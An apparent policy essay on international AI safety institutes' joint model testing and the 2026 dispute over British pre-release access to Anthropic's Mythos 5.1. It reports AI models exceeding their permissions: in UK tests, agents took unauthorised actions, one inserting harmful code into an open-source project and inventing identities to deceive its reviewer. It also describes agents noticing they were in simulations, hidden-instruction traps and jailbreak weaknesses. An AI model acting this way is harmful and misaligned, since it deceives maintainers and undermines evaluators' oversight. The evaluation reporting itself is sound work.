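For the first exercise, the institutes chose old, easy, public tests because they wanted to compare their methods. The three lead institutes gave Meta's Llama model the same school maths problems. It scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they then swapped code and logs. The gaps came from limits on the length of the model's output and from how each institute's software extracted the final answer. With those settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

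The reading test results were harder to reconcile. The test includes questions with no answer, to see whether a model will invent one. The American institute's score was 82.7%, Singapore's 77.5% and Britain's 73.3%. This time the institutes found no bug to fix, but they had instructed the model differently. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions. The others gave basic instructions, though Singapore added four worked examples. The American score was therefore closer to the model's best performance, while the British score reflected its performance with little help. A government worried about a determined attacker needs to know the model's best performance, but a business choosing a model for its staff may prefer to know how it performs with little help.

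Two institutes can measure the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they score attempts differently. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in 20% of single attempts, and both institutes call a model "capable" if its success rate is above 50%. The first institute counts single attempts, reports 20% and raises no concern. The second gives the model five attempts and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the second institute reports 67% and warns that the model is capable. This kind of fragmentation is easy to fix if each institute publishes the result of every attempt, so that the other can recalculate the score by its own rule.

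Real models are about this erratic. In the cyber part of the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two openly available models on 79 small hacking and coding tasks, with ten attempts at each. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. So on roughly half the tasks, whether a model passed could depend on how the attempts were counted.

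The testers also varied the instructions, the tools, the length of each attempt and the "temperature", which sets how random a model's output is. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, while high temperatures worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of test mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, than on the easier tasks. Two institutes that pick different tests will therefore disagree more than two that word their prompts differently. Attempts beyond the first five or so did little to reduce the uncertainty, which is useful for small institutes.

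Agreeing on methods beforehand also saved work. For the cyber tests of February 2025, the members settled their prompts at the start and all read the results in Inspect, the British software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made their review faster than in November.

### What testing in other languages found

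The second exercise was the clearest case for having many institutes. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and Singapore ran them on two models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not, and native speakers then marked the answers too.

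Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreak prompts. For privacy, however, safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages.

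The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Its most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one test, the model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. Its answer included a warning but also explained what the sample would need. The judge passed the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer failed it. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have overestimated the safeguards, and it could not have discovered the error without speakers of the language.

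Canada's reviewers found a problem with one prompt that translation could not fix. It tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It gave each agent 156 tasks per language in a simulated setting. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Even the weakest category in the chatbot exercise had a better result than the best one here.

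These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because a fail did not always mean harm. On some of the innocent tasks, an agent also failed if it refused or could not work its tools, and in English roughly 30% of innocent tasks broke down during execution. A few agents detected that they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved. The two automated judges did worse than in February. Their verdicts differed from those of humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network would need better scoring before governments could rely on such tests.

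### Who ran the tests, and where the Americans went

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to reconstruct each member's part in the three exercises. Britain and Singapore had leading roles and ran models in all three. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. The reports record translation, human marking and analysis by Canada and Kenya, but don't mention either country running models.

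Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, adding risks that the public test sets had covered thinly. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools, which were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", in which an institute can contribute to a test without being able to repeat or check it. Money alone does not explain the gap, since Canada is rich and had it too. The reports may also understate what the smaller members did, and some members may have preferred a limited role. Having one institute run the tests avoids duplication but gives up much of the independent checking.

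The American role shrank with each exercise. The Network's summary of the second lists the US among the members that gave input and analysis on the cyber tests, so Rachovitsa's claim that the US took no part in the second or third is slightly too strong. The US was absent from the third, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. That exercise was published in July 2025, the same month CAISI was testing ChatGPT Agent. The Americans were still cooperating, but with one close ally and two American companies, on systems that mattered more to them than the models in the Network's trials.

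By October 2026 the Network had not published a fourth exercise, but some members continued testing in pairs. The Korean and Singaporean institutes jointly tested whether agents could finish ordinary office tasks without leaking sensitive data, and reported the test in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

### The Network drops "safety"

Rachovitsa reported in November 2025 that the United States and Britain had proposed a new name for the Network and that the other members had rejected it. A few weeks later, at a meeting in San Diego, the other members dropped their opposition, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities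 and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the renaming under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The timing suggests that the name change was a concession to Washington. If so, it conceded little, because the Network had already spent its first year on measurement. Its first trial used school maths, and according to the reports on the later trials, the test results were not the main point. The new name did narrow the group's stated purpose, since its founding mission had included research on the risks of advanced AI. The United States remained a listed member, but the announcement did not say who attended the San Diego meeting, and American testers did not take part in another published joint exercise.

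The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points on which the members agreed. Several follow directly from the joint exercises, and none sets a score at which a government should worry. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and then choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, check transcripts for faults and consider more than one language. They should also report each test separately and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

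The members left five questions open:

- whether a test needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm;
- what to test first when money and staff are short;
- which information to share and which to withhold;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it.

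In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, meant for outside evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and tests, making results comparable, getting appropriate performance from a model, and keeping logs and finding bugs. The section on comparability deals with the settings and scoring rules on which the three institutes had differed in 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American guideline. American methods therefore remained more visible in the Network than American testers, which fits CAISI's instruction to lead on standards.

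Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that a test will inform. Canada's argued for sharing as openly as possible, but withholding sensitive material on weapons and hacking as well as detailed jailbreak methods. These exceptions are sensible, since a published jailbreak helps attackers too. They also mean that the Network's shared methods are least able to cover the tests that CAISI and the British institute run for OpenAI and Anthropic, where most of the details are sensitive and the companies decide which governments get access.

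## Washington asks for first access to new models, July–December 2026

For three years the companies had decided which governments could test their unreleased models, but during 2026 the US government began to make some of those decisions. An executive order in June provided for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner, on a "voluntary" basis, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

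Ten days later the administration restricted all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly over a suspected flaw in their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the rule was so complex to follow. The administration lifted the controls around the start of July. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concluded that countries relying on American models now had to consider that Washington could withhold them "at will".

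OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that June, reportedly also at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

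### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British tests

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and blocks some sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos allows that work, and Anthropic offered it only to selected US organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

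The British institute had already tested earlier versions. In April it reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes 122 later test runs in which the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented identities to win over the person who reviews changes. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards, so the runs did not resemble ordinary use.

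Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in the company's own simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test did not predict behaviour in the real world. The British institute could have checked the improvement with different tests while Anthropic still had time to change the safeguards.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it left the institute out. The limit to US organisations does not fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the British test it. The company had paused some outside cyber evaluations in August after the institute reported the unauthorised actions. That may have contributed, though no published statement connects the two.

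The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AI policy, pointed out that the institute had tested another model from around the same time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release in early September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* therefore said the missing test might be a one-off decision by one company, and suggested watching the next launch.

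### The request from the White House

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

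Unnamed people in two governments gave the same account, which is much better evidence than a single leak. But the White House did not reply to questions, and neither company would comment. It is unclear whether the request came before 1 September. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the American intervention had prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1.

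Anthropic announced that access was limited to US organisations and promised to work with the US government to reach "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to the model.

One of the two reasons the senior US official gave Politico for the request was that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since whoever gets it first can fix the flaws or exploit them. It is a weaker reason for excluding testers, who work on the companies' own servers under the 2023 arrangement. Geoffrey Irving, who has since left his post as the British institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian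 that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, the risk of a leak is greater at the companies than among the testers.

The official's other reason was "because they're American companies". No precaution by the British institute could resolve that objection. The official added that American review came first for every new frontier model. If so, the earlier British tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra may have followed American ones, and Washington may have been asking Britain only to test second. Waiting could still leave Britain no time to test a model before its release.

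On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. By then Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days. Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). As that account describes it, the change allows developers to share models with Britain without going against the administration, but does not require them to.

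### Why a request was enough

Britain's access rested on agreements with the companies, and the 2024 memorandum between the two institutes gave neither of them a right to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had very little to lose by turning the British institute away, since doing so broke no law and carried no fine. They could lose heavily by refusing the White House, because the administration had shown in June that it could cut off foreign customers at short notice.

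The American request may have had no more legal force than the British agreements. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that when the White House intervened earlier over who could use Mythos, the government had no specific authority to block the model and no fixed threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) questioned whether such controls work, since restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

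Voluntary testing had worked well while both governments wanted it, because developers could satisfy London and Washington without putting one ahead of the other. When the two governments wanted different things, Washington, which had jurisdiction over the developers, got its way at first. It relented after a minister lobbied against its position, which suggests that the relationship between the governments still had some influence even when the agreements had none.

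### The American institute moves towards the White House

CAISI, the US institute, had problems of its own while the administration was claiming first access. In May it had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But details of the new agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters.

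The institute also kept losing directors. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes an official saying the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs the institute's parent agency, NIST, took over as acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

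By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story about British access, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked companies to keep models from the British. A White House official said the move would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

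Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

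Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. More influence and money would also help foreign partners, because an institute with the president's backing can probably get models and staff that one deep inside the Commerce Department cannot. But partners also need to know whether the institute reports what it finds.

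Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and the American institute would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the American institute always reports its findings and reports no flaw this time, the British institute should lower its estimate of the chance to about 9%. If someone suppresses half of the American findings, the estimate should fall only to about 15% when no flaw is reported. If the American institute never reports flaws, the estimate should stay at 20%.

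Britain may still receive American findings in private, as the 2024 memorandum intended. The Network's smaller members have fewer alternatives, because most of them have no early access and depend on what the two large institutes publish. In 2024 anyone could compare the American and British results on o1, but outsiders cannot make such a comparison if one institute publishes nothing.

### What Britain and others did next

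Other governments kept building institutes and partnerships. Germany, which had taken part in the Network only through the EU, decided in June to create its own institute. The row over British testing cannot have caused that decision, because it began three months later. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October. These partnerships can spread methods and staff, but neither Germany nor Canada can supply the models that Washington had asked companies to hold back.

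In Britain the dispute strengthened the case for making access a legal duty. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's November report, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

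A legal duty would help against a company that preferred not to cooperate, and it would give a willing company a reason for cooperating that it could give Washington. But it might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Governments can usually set conditions for products sold in their own markets, but Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers. The EU has the same difficulty, even though its AI Office can now compel developers to cooperate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, started testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. If Washington banned a model's export, a British law could put the developer under conflicting legal duties, and it would probably obey US law.

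Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggested that the institute rely less on early access in the first place. They proposed that it:

- turn Inspect, its testing software, into the standard tool for private evaluation firms as well as governments;
- help set the requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, which the national accreditation body could then certify;
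- research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

Most of this work could continue if Washington made another such request, and Britain could do it with any partner. However, some of it would require a wider mandate for Britain's AI institute, and certifying testing firms would not replace finding flaws before release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic about the current approach. He called any British AI strategy that relied on the AI institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

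The government chose to expand the institute's international role. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said the government would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but does not specify the institute's share. Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He asked the companies to cooperate but announced no law requiring them to do so.

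### More institutes, or more demands on the same companies?

Supporters of having several institutes can point to CAISSI, which had no permanent director and published no research while the British institute went on testing and reporting. If the world had relied on the American institute alone, the public would have lost its main official source of findings. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion of the British a "worrying precedent", partly because they had more capacity than the Americans.

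This protection works only when institutes fail for different reasons. A budget cut in Washington does not stop work in London, but an American decision to keep models in the United States affects every foreign institute at once. Adding Germany's institute to the list would not have given anyone earlier access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's size and expertise did not help it either, except perhaps by giving Narayan a stronger argument.

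Institutes ask the same few companies for staff time, secure access and special versions of their models. This is a real burden, but a smaller one than the number of institutes suggests, since most of the Network's members do not test unreleased models. Neither the US official nor Anthropic gave this workload as a reason for keeping Mythos 5.1 from the British.

The order of testing can matter more than the number of testers. Suppose a company finishes a model three weeks before launch, and each institute needs two weeks to test it. If the American and British institutes start together, as they did with o1 in 2024, both finish a week before launch. If the British have to wait for the Americans, they get only one week, and a third institute gets none. The company can then delay the launch and lose money and customers, or release the model before the later tests are done. If one government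 always goes first, each additional institute is therefore more expensive for the companies and less useful to everyone else.
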